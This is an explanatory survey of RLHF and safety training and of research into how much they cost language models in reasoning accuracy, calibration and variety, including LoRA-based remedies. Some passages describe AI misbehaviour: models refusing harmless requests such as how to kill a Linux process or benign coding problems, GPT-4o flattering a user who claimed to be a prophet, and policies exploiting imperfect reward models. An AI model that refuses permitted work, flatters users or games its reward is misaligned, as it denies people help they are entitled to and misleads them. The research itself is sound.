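# Can newer training methods keep RLHF's behavioural gains with less damage to reasoning?

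## How RLHF changes a model, and what counts as damage to reasoning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and most large chat models have since used some version of it. RLHF and the safety training developed around it make models more helpful and more likely to refuse harmful requests. In many experiments, the trained model also reasons less well than before. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and many newer methods are designed to reduce or remove it. Whether they do depends on what the training changes in the model and on what one counts as reasoning.

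### From raw text to a chat model

During pretraining, a language model processes a large part of the public web and learns to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The result, a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, also named Bush but answered as an assistant would, giving the dates of his two terms and then stopping.

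The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them token by token, using the same loss function as in pretraining. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe became the standard, used roughly 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million.

Next comes the reward model, which turns human comparisons into a number. It takes a prompt x and a whole answer y and returns one score, r(x, y). Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depend only on the gap between their scores:

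P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that people will prefer the first is 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. A higher score for an answer therefore means that people would probably pick it over the alternatives. That answer may still be wrong, because people sometimes pick a confident, wordy answer over a better one.

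In the last step the language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy (π), writes answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts its weights so that the scores go up. Developers do not let it chase the score freely. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this step (π₀) and charge a penalty for moving away from it:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old one's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The exact solution gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the old model gave a blunt answer 80 per cent of the time and a warm one 20 per cent, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The warm answer's probability rises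 to about 40 per cent with β at 1, and to about 93 per cent with β at 0.25.

Two features of this objective matter for reasoning. First, it rewards correctness only to the extent that the people who compared the answers noticed errors and the reward model learned their preference. Second, trainers compute the penalty only on answers to the training prompts, so it does not directly limit drift on other prompts, such as maths problems when the training set is all conversation.

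The penalty exists because reward models measure what people want imperfectly. With enough optimization, the reward score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Lambert reproduces a test by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split their comparison data in half, fitted one reward model to each half and trained against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The tax is a related problem, and concern about it is about as old as RLHF for chat models. The InstructGPT team saw performance drop on public language benchmarks, so they added a third term to the objective that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text.

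### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the usual algorithm in early RLHF. Alongside the policy, it trains a value function, another network that estimates, at each token, the reward still to come. The advantage is the reward actually received minus the value function's prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, but it limits each update. With a limit of 20 per cent, once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model wrote the answer, making it more likely does not improve the training objective any further.

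Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, drops the value function, so it doesn't need memory for an extra network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. In the standard version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a correct step or a mistaken one. GRPO normally keeps a KL penalty, though many developers who adapted RLHF code for reasoning training switched it off.

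Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on a file of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or fresh answers from the policy. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the frozen copy. Researchers treat DPO as a member of the RLHF family because it is derived from the same reward-minus-KL objective, although it involves no reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both can become less probable. This often happens in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling faster, and Lambert notes that researchers do not understand well how this affects the rest of the model's behaviour.

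Current pipelines have more stages than the 2022 recipe. The most important addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces human preferences with a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs the code. It produced the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented early case, went through SFT on worked reasoning, a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, another round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, and a final run that mixed checkable rewards with preference rewards. Such a model has more reasoning ability to lose than a 2022 chat model had. Its weaknesses are also harder to trace, since they could have come from any of the four stages.

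### What the training is meant to buy

For the purposes of the tax, a behavioural gain is an improvement in how the model treats the person using it: more helpful answers, a better tone, and refusal of harmful requests. Developers usually score helpfulness and tone by comparing answers. On the Arena platform, for instance, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The usual measure of refusal is the attack success rate (also called the harmful score), which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer.

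That number depends heavily on the test. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct, before any further training, had an attack success rate of 1.4 per cent on AdvBench and 34 per cent on SORRY-Bench, two public collections of harmful requests. A claim that a method "achieves safety" therefore means little unless it names the test set.

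A model can also get an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, so careful studies report over-refusal too, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. In a well-known example from 2023, a user asked a chat model how to kill a Linux process (that is, close a program) and got a lecture on the ethics of harming living beings. Lambert uses it to illustrate the "too much RLHF" complaint of the time, but he mostly blames choices about data and deployment, such as the instructions that developers placed before every conversation, rather than the training method alone.

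### Four senses of reasoning quality

Accuracy on hard problems is what nearly every study of the tax reports, and four benchmarks come up again and again:

- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, covering algebra, geometry, number theory and more.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has fifteen problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is almost useless.
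- GPQA has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard for an outsider even with a search engine. Guessing among the four options earns 25 per cent.

Studies that use AIME usually pool the two exams from one year, which gives only thirty problems, so a single problem moves the score by over three points. Researchers can average over repeated attempts, but a three-point loss on a single run is very weak evidence that a model's reasoning has got worse.

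Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. A model that gets 60 problems in 100 right and reports 60 per cent confidence in each answer is well calibrated. If it still gets 60 right after training but now reports 95 per cent confidence, its accuracy has not changed, but its confidence no longer helps anyone decide when to check its work.

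Variety means the range of solutions a model tries when it gets several attempts at a problem. Suppose two models each score 30 per cent on a single attempt at 100 problems. The first has a 30 per cent chance on every problem and varies its approach each time, so with ten independent attempts it will solve about 97 of them on average. The second always solves the same 30 problems and repeats the same failed approach on the other 70, so ten attempts leave it at 30. A single-attempt benchmark would not show this difference, which matters to anyone who runs a model many times and keeps the best result. It also matters for further reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce good solutions that the model produces.

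The KL penalty does rather little to preserve variety in a model's answers. In the direction RLHF uses, the penalty is large when the new model favours answers the old one almost never gave, and mild when the new model stops giving some of the old answers. If the old model spread its probability evenly over four solutions and the new one always writes the first, the divergence is only log 4, about 1.4, even though three of the four solutions are lost. Moving all the probability to an answer the old model gave once in a million tries produces a divergence of about 13.8.

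In the remaining sense, reasoning is damaged when it follows the user's wishes instead of the evidence, a failure called sycophancy. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering; when one user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", the model responded with admiration. Lambert attributes such behaviour partly to preference data that gives more weight to being supportive than to being accurate.

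An accuracy score can miss sycophancy. Suppose a model correctly answers 14 to a geometry problem both before and after RLHF. If the prompt also includes the sentence "My tutor got 12," the model before RLHF still works through the problem and answers 14, but the model after RLHF writes a tidy derivation that ends at 12. A benchmark made up of only the problems, without such remarks, would show no change.

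Most measurements of the alignment tax cover only accuracy. Showing that a method restores a model's earlier score on MATH therefore settles only one of the four questions about damage to reasoning.

### The tax, and the frontier behind it

In its simplest form the tax is a subtraction: accuracy after training minus accuracy before. A negative result means that the training cost something. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write this down for reasoning models in safety training. If J(before) and J(after) are average scores on harmless reasoning tasks, then

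safety tax = max(0, J(before) − J(after))

If a score falls from 70 to 62 per cent, the tax is 8 points, and if it rises from 70 to 73, the tax is zero. "Alignment tax" is broader and covers any general ability lost to training for desired behaviour, including coding and instruction-following. "Safety tax" is the reasoning accuracy that a reasoning model loses through safety training.

The size of the measured tax depends on the starting point. Niu and colleagues start from Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which had already been through their makers' full post-training. They therefore measure only the damage from one more round of safety training, since any damage from the makers' own rounds is already part of the baseline. Measuring the tax is also harder when safety and reasoning training run together. If accuracy goes from 70 to 72 but would have reached 76 without the safety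 training, there is no tax by the definition above, even though the model is 4 points below what it could have reached. Sun and colleagues switch to comparing with what the model could have reached when they analyse single training steps.

Niu and colleagues define the aim of the newer methods as a constrained problem, which is to find the safest model whose general performance falls by no more than a small tolerance ε. This is stricter than the more common approach of maximising a weighted sum of safety and ability scores, where a large enough gain in safety can offset any loss of ability. However, the constraint protects only what the performance test measures. If the test measures accuracy on maths problems, calibration and variety can fall without violating the constraint.

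This example uses three invented models, all derived from an original that answers 40 per cent of harmful requests and solves 72 per cent of a set of maths problems.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 71% |
| B | 5% | 66% |
| C | 8% | 61% |

B is both safer and more accurate than C, so there is no reason to choose C. A is more accurate than B, but B is safer. A and B therefore form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both counts. With ε at 2 points, the accuracy floor is 70 per cent and only A meets it. With ε at 6 points, the floor falls to 66 per cent, and B is chosen because it also meets the floor and is safer than A.

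Now suppose a new method produces a model with 12 per cent harmful answers and 69 per cent accuracy. This model reasons better than B but is less safe, and running B's training for fewer steps might have produced much the same result. The new method has therefore only moved along the existing frontier. A model with 5 per cent harmful answers and 71 per cent accuracy would establish a new frontier, and "less damage" should mean this kind of improvement. Many papers report one version of each method at one level of safety, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart.

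### Refusal training is not RLHF

Much of the recent evidence on the tax comes from methods other than RLHF. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) divides the safety methods for reasoning models into reinforcement learning and SFT on curated safety demonstrations. Many of the sharpest reported losses come from the SFT group. In a typical SFT experiment, researchers collect harmful prompts, pair each with a short safety analysis and a refusal (often written by a different model), and train a reasoning model to reproduce these responses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures its improvement against plain SFT on two such datasets, DirectRefusal and R1-ACT.

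Training like this differs from the pipeline above in ways that plausibly affect reasoning. The model learns to imitate text it did not write, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers. It is trained to reproduce every token of the example and gets no signal about how good other answers are. Plain SFT also has no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

An experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), which Lambert recounts, shows how differently reinforcement learning and SFT can affect a model. They trained a model to navigate city streets with absolute directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while SFT cut it from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent. The size of this gap will not transfer to safety training, because the task was navigation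 and the test was designed to penalise rote learning. The result is still a good reason not to treat a large loss after refusal SFT as an estimate of the damage from RLHF, or to assume that a remedy for one will help with the other.

Studies that use reinforcement learning also need careful interpretation, because the feedback may not come from people. Sun and colleagues first use SFT on refusals, then train with GRPO, but another language model gives the safety scores, so no person compares answers. Their results are more relevant to the reinforcement learning in RLHF than to the human feedback.

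## How large the measured losses are

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3, the model it was built from. After PPO, scores fell on SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (similar questions that also need arithmetic), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of an everyday scene) and French-to-English translation, though the paper also reported a partial remedy. Only DROP resembles the multi-step problems that later studies use. The behavioural gain was large, with people preferring the biggest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time.

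Adding the pretraining term to the objective raised scores on all the affected benchmarks. The HellaSwag score ended up above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below. The term hardly changed how often people preferred the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a heavier KL penalty, which worked less well. It lowered the reward significantly and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. One plausible reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, while pretraining text covers far more of what the benchmarks test.

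GPT-4 showed a different pattern a year later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and RLHF greatly improved the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. But calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, got worse. OpenAI measured it on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, treating the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D as its confidence. It then grouped the answers by confidence and plotted each group's accuracy. Confidence and accuracy generally matched before post-training but matched less closely afterwards, and OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The exam scores alone would not have revealed this loss. OpenAI withheld the details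 of its training method, so outsiders can't tell which stage caused it.

### Refusal training on reasoning models

Much larger accuracy losses have since appeared in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a DeepSeek model they call DeepSeek-32B. All three began as the same chat model, Qwen 32B Instruct, and differ in the reasoning data their makers added. Huang's team ran SFT on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, updating every weight.

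The team tried two kinds of example. In the DirectRefusal dataset, every harmful question comes with the same one-line chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. In SafeChain, which Jiang and colleagues had published earlier, the refusal follows a long chain of thought about the request. The team measured each model's harmful score by asking it 1,000 harmful questions and having a classifier judge the answers.

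Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.40 per cent on AIME 2024, GPQA and 500 MATH problems. Training on short refusals cut this average to 32.49 per cent and the harmful score from 60.4 to 0.8. The original Qwen model had averaged 40.76 per cent, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. Training on reasoned refusals left average accuracy at 56.31 per cent, but the harmful score fell only to 30.8, almost double the original Qwen model's 16.7.

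The 31-point loss is far too big to be chance, but the 7-point loss is less certain. On AIME, s1.1-32B went from solving 12 of the 30 problems to solving 9, and those three problems account for nearly half of the drop in the average. The MATH result is stronger evidence, because a fall from 91.6 to 87.4 per cent on 500 problems is harder to attribute to chance. It also contradicts Jiang and colleagues, who reported that training on SafeChain improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

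The 31-point loss may also include reasoning that the model can still do but no longer attempts. DirectRefusal contains only harmful questions and short refusals. After five passes over such data, a model might refuse a maths problem, or get it wrong by answering without working through it, and the benchmark would mark both as wrong. Huang and colleagues do not report how often either happened.

The team reported GPQA accuracy and the harmful score for all three models. Each cell below gives the two figures in that order, in per cent.

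| Model | Before safety training | Short refusals | Reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 35.4 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.6 / 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

Training on short refusals made every model much safer but lowered reasoning scores by 15 to 23 points. Reasoned refusals had mixed effects and made only two models safer. DeepSeek-32B, the less improved of the two, lost about one point, or two questions if the team used GPQA's 198-question Diamond subset, as the percentages suggest. Huang and colleagues guess that the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain training text, so it resembled what DeepSeek-32B would write anyway.

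LIMO-32B lost eight points of accuracy after training on reasoned refusals and became no safer. This result doesn't show the trade-off between safety and reasoning that the team concludes seems unavoidable when a model is trained for one after the other. In one of the team's examples, s1.1-32B also became less accurate without becoming safer. A user asked for "the f word" in Spanish, and before safety training the model found a vulgar verb beginning with f. After training on SafeChain, it still tried to help, but it listed other swear words and wrongly decided that Spanish has no equivalent starting with that letter.

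All of these runs used SFT. The team itself warns that the findings may not carry over to safety training by reinforcement learning.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Niu and colleagues tested eight existing training methods to compare with their own null-space method, and the results are some of the evidence closest to RLHF. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with about 27,000 training examples. Human annotators had labelled its answers as safe or unsafe and, separately, ranked them by helpfulness.

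Four of the eight methods are enough to show the range:

- DPO on safety labels prefers the safe answer to the unsafe one.
- SafeRLHF uses PPO to maximise a reward for helpfulness, subject to a limit on harm.
- W-DOOR balances a safety objective against a general one.
- BFPO adds general training data to the safety data.

| Model and training | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy | Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench |
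|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 75.4% | 27.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama, DPO on safety labels | 62.6% | 22.9% | 14.8% |
| Llama, SafeRLHF | 51.7% | 13.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, W-DOOR | 71.1% | 20.1% | 30.5% |
| Llama, BFPO | 78.3% | 28.1% | 29.7% |
| Qwen, before | 81.7% | 74.8% | 41.9% |
| Qwen, DPO on safety labels | 80.7% | 74.3% | 40.9% |
| Qwen, SafeRLHF | 75.3% | 44.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen, W-DOOR | 57.9% | 37.2% | 15.0% |
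| Qwen, BFPO | 83.9% | 74.6% | 34.3% |

SafeRLHF produced some of the worst losses, at 24 points on GSM8K for Llama and 30 points on MATH for Qwen. It also raised the attack success rate in 12 of 14 cases across seven safety tests on each model. Both models became less helpful too, with win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, falling from about 95 per cent to between 50 and 60. Since safety, helpfulness and maths all got worse together, the most likely explanation is that the training went badly, rather than that maths ability was traded for safety. Niu's team used the official scripts for every baseline, but settings that suit one model can fail on another, and researchers promoting a rival method have little reason to tune the baselines thoroughly.

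DPO on safety labels lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy by about 13 points and Qwen's by only one. But the training barely changed Qwen's safety, so the smaller loss doesn't show that Qwen is the sturdier model. Qwen came out slightly worse than before on four of the seven safety tests, while Llama's share of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell by 19 points. W-DOOR had the opposite pattern. Qwen's GSM8K accuracy fell by 24 points and its share of harmful answers by 27, while both fell by about four points for Llama. In these four runs, the model that gained more safety also lost more accuracy.

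BFPO is an exception to that pattern, since both models gained two or three points on GSM8K and gave fewer harmful answers on SORRY-Bench. Qwen also improved on the other six safety tests and stayed level on MATH, though it lost about a point and a half on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems. On Llama, BFPO kept far more accuracy than DPO but improved safety on SORRY-Bench much less. Niu and colleagues claim that their method keeps nearly all of the accuracy and most of the safety gain without adding general data to the training.

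The team reports a standard deviation over three runs for each result. For GSM8K, almost all of these figures match, to the second decimal, the sampling error expected from one pass over the benchmark's 1,319 test problems, so they probably do not measure how much accuracy would change if someone repeated the training. Losses of 13 or 24 points are too large for this to cast doubt on them, but it does cast doubt on differences of one or two points between methods.

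In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to VibeThinker-3B, an open reasoning model with three billion parameters. They used 800 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Another language model graded the answers, and a KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. Accuracy on 200 maths problems fell from 93.0 to 88.0 per cent. The share of unsafe responses went from 15.4 to 15.2 per cent (95 per cent interval for the change, −1.9 to +1.6 points).

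This is another loss of reasoning with no clear gain in safety, and the loss is only ten problems. If the two scores were independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be almost three points. Latif and colleagues were also testing GRPO as a competitor to their own method, and they caution that the two runs used different amounts of data and computation. The result gives reason to doubt that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids the tax automatically, but it is too weak to estimate how large the tax usually is.

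### Calibration and variety

Accuracy results vary considerably. Results from calibration studies since GPT-4 are more consistent, and they suggest that preference training is a cause of poorer calibration.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the Mistral 7B base model with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. It measures confidence over meanings, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as the same answer. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The DPO version had also gone through SFT, so the comparison points to the DPO stage as the cause.

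The paper's explanation is based on the loss function. Pretraining and SFT use a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If an answer is right 70 per cent of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 70 per cent has an average loss of 0.61. Giving it 95 per cent raises the average loss to 0.93, so overconfidence increases the loss. DPO's loss falls as the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer widens, and that gap need not match how often the answer is correct. The theory covers answers that a model gives without a written chain of thought, so it doesn't settle how reasoning models behave.

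*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) extends the argument to PPO and GRPO. Its theoretical analysis concludes that both, like DPO, make models overconfident because they exploit the reward. For example, if answer A is right 70 per cent of the time and answer B 30 per cent, a policy maximises its expected reward by always answering A, so training should push its probability for A towards 100 per cent.

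The same paper tested confidence scores on five models and seven tasks. SFT raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It does not measure calibration. A model that reported 99 per cent confidence in every correct answer and 95 per cent in every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC despite being far too confident in its wrong answers. For models already trained with reinforcement learning, the paper proposes a further round of SFT based on the model's own outputs.

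*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an expected calibration error of 0.1953 after DPO in one comparison, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by nearly 20 percentage points on average. This measure groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The figure is the trained model's total error, some of which may have been there before DPO.

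Much of the calibration error seems repairable. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same factor, reduced it to 0.1126 without changing the model's top choice. Fine-tuning for calibration brought it down to 0.0239. A variant that put more weight on accuracy ended at 0.0897, so there was some tension between the two goals. A low calibration error is of little use unless accuracy also holds up. In an extreme test, the researchers trained for calibration alone and got an error near zero with an accuracy of 25 per cent, about what a model would get by guessing among four options.

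There is less evidence on variety, because the accuracy scores above do not measure it, but the calibration work offers some indirect evidence. If confidence is the probability a model gives to one meaning, then an overconfident model's repeated samples agree too often. For example, a model might give the same final answer in 90 samples out of 100 on questions where that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. The theory in *Know When You're Wrong* predicts that the DPO version of Mistral is miscalibrated in this direction. If so, its final answers have become less varied than they should be, though it could still reach them by many different routes.

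In an older study, Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT pairs of sentences designed to reveal social bias and measured how evenly it divided its probability between them. It divided its probability less evenly when they told it to be respectful. They found no clear pattern in the bias, and the instructed models seemed to them to be more certain whether or not the favoured sentence was a stereotype. Choosing between two ready-made sentences is very different from choosing between proofs, so this result is at most suggestive for reasoning.

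### Seeds, learning rates and model size

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, and a different seed can produce a noticeably different model. Latif and colleagues trained each version of VibeThinker-3B with a single seed. They tested the same saved models twice with matching recorded settings, always taking the most probable next token, which should remove most of the randomness. Yet the GRPO model was 3.0 points less safe than the original in one test and 5.5 points safer in the other. They therefore based their main safety comparison on eight sampled responses to each of 200 prompts. This addresses the noise in testing but not the variation between training seeds.

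The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, could matter just as much. Huang and colleagues used one rate (5 × 10⁻⁵) and five passes for all three models, and they report results for each dataset only before and after training. Perhaps s1.1-32B had already learned to refuse after the first pass, and the other four mostly reduced its accuracy. A lower rate might have produced most of the safety gain while losing only a fraction of the 31 points, or it might have changed neither safety nor accuracy.

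Latif and colleagues made one comparison that isolates a single setting. Their own method makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each step, scores them and moves the weights towards the better ones. They ran it with and without a pull back towards the original weights, using the same 30 training prompts. With the pull, 9.9 per cent of responses were unsafe and maths accuracy was 92.5 per cent. Without it, 13.8 per cent were unsafe and accuracy was 91.5 per cent. The difference in safety was statistically clear, but the difference in accuracy was only two problems, which is too small to be meaningful. The training achieved much only with the pull, which did no visible damage to reasoning. A test without the pull might have made the whole method look ineffective.

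The effect of model size is harder to isolate. VibeThinker has 3 billion parameters, the models that Niu and colleagues trained have 7 and 8 billion, and those in the refusal experiments have 32 billion. Each group used different training data and mostly different benchmarks. The largest InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters, but its measured regressions were mainly in reading and translation. To learn whether the tax shrinks as models grow, researchers would have to use the same training recipe at several sizes, with enough seeds at each size to distinguish a trend from random variation.

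## The view that the damage comes from where the weights move

Refusing is a fairly simple behaviour, since the model only has to recognise a harmful request and give one of a few standard replies. Some researchers argue that learning to do this should take only a small change to the network. Ordinary training places no limit on the change, so it alters every weight matrix in many directions. Most of those alterations add nothing to safety, and some disturb weights that the model needs for reasoning. If this is right, the damage to reasoning is a side effect of unnecessary weight changes, and a method that restricts the update should keep the safety gain while avoiding most of the damage.

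### Limiting the number of directions

A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper, freezes the original matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The fixed number α sets the scale of the correction. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the output. At rank 1, the correction depends on a single feature of the input and adds a fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that feature. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-1 correction requires training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

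Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that this restriction removes most of the safety tax. To measure the effect of ordinary training, they first trained every weight of an open 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on refusals, then computed the stable rank of the change in each layer's weights.

Stable rank counts the directions in a matrix but gives little weight to the weak ones. Any matrix splits into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. An update with strengths 10, 1 and 1 has a rank of 3 but a stable rank of only 1.02, while an update with ten equal strengths has a stable rank of 10. In most layers of the DeepSeek model, the update's stable rank was between about 40 and 100. Other researchers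 had found that one or a few directions in a model's activations could control refusal, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that most of this change was unnecessary.

To test the idea, they trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal, the set of short refusals that lowered s1.1-32B's accuracy by about 31 points when Huang and colleagues used it. Full training ran for five passes over the data and LoRA for ten. LoRA had rank 1 and applied only to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. They measured safety on 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and checked the results on a second set. They measured reasoning on AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, with eight attempts at each question. They tested after every pass so they could compare the two methods at several levels of safety.

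Full training made the models safe but less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe and kept accuracy close to the original level. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on AIME, but the 7-billion-parameter model improved across the tasks.

Further tests on the 14-billion-parameter model examined how small the update could be and still work. A rank-1 update gave the best trade-off on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Adding LoRA to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, made little difference. Each MLP block contains three matrices: an up-projection that expands a token's representation, a gate that scales the expanded components, and a down-projection that compresses the result. Updating only the up-projection worked about as well as updating all three, and better on programming.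 Updating only the gate or only the down-projection worked less well.

The position of the layers mattered too. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained 16 of the model's 48 layers at a time, and training layers 17 to 32 worked better than training layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. It matched training the whole network on AIME and GPQA and did slightly worse on programming. The experiment suggests that the middle layers are the best ones to train, but the groups overlap, so it doesn't show exactly where the useful layers begin and end.

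Full training lost some of its accuracy on the programming tests because the models refused harmless problems. The usual test software begins each answer with a sentence that introduces a script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence because it pushed the fully trained models into writing code when they would "otherwise often refuse to answer". LoRA may therefore have helped mainly by stopping refusal from spreading to harmless problems. This is a benefit, but it is not evidence that full training damaged the weights the model uses to solve them.

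The comparison also doesn't show whether the number of directions mattered or only the size of the update. Both methods used the same learning rate, but practitioners usually give LoRA a higher one, so the rate may have been low for LoRA and high for full training. A full-training run at a lower rate would have helped to separate the two explanations.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports a different outcome from a related experiment with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in four bits. The model was s1.1-7B, the training data was again DirectRefusal, and the rank was 16. Average reasoning accuracy was 58.0 per cent, against 57.8 before training, but the average safety score stayed at 38.3 per cent. Five of the eight benchmark scores were the same to one decimal place as before training, so the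 training seems to have barely changed the model.

The learning rate in that experiment was a fifth of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's, which may explain part of the failure. The difference can't easily explain all of it, because the same settings raised the safety score to 98.7 per cent when the model was trained on examples it had rewritten in its own words. LoRA's success therefore seems to depend on the training text as well as the rank.

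### Why surplus rank should cause damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support their method with a theory about a much simpler system, a single matrix fitted by linear regression. They start with a matrix that perfectly solves an old task, which stands for reasoning, and then train it on a new task, which stands for safety. The useful inputs for the two tasks lie in perpendicular directions, but each task's data also contains a little noise in the other's directions.

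Noise in the safety data causes the forgetting. Anything in the reasoning directions of that data should not affect the output, so training can reduce the error slightly by shrinking the weights in those directions towards zero. With enough steps, full training erases the old solution. The theorem shows that the final error on the old task is at least C, the error of a model that always outputs zero.

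LoRA can change only r directions. Fitting the new task reduces the error most, so training uses the available directions for that first. If the new task needs s directions and r is larger, the surplus goes towards deleting the strongest directions of the old solution. The damage then has a limit:

error on the old task ≤ C · (r − s) / D, plus a negligible remainder

Here D is the stable rank of the old solution, which serves as the dimension of the ability to be kept. An ability spread over many directions loses little when training deletes one of them. If r is too large by 1, the limit is below 1 per cent of C when D is 118.5, about 6 per cent when D is 15.5, and 83 per cent when D is 1.2. Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated these three cases and found that a wide range of ranks worked well for both tasks at the highest D, only a narrow range did at the middle D, and none did at the lowest.

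If the rank is too low, however, the correction can't fit the new task. For example, if the new solution has a stable rank of 4, a rank-1 correction leaves at least 75 per cent of C as error.

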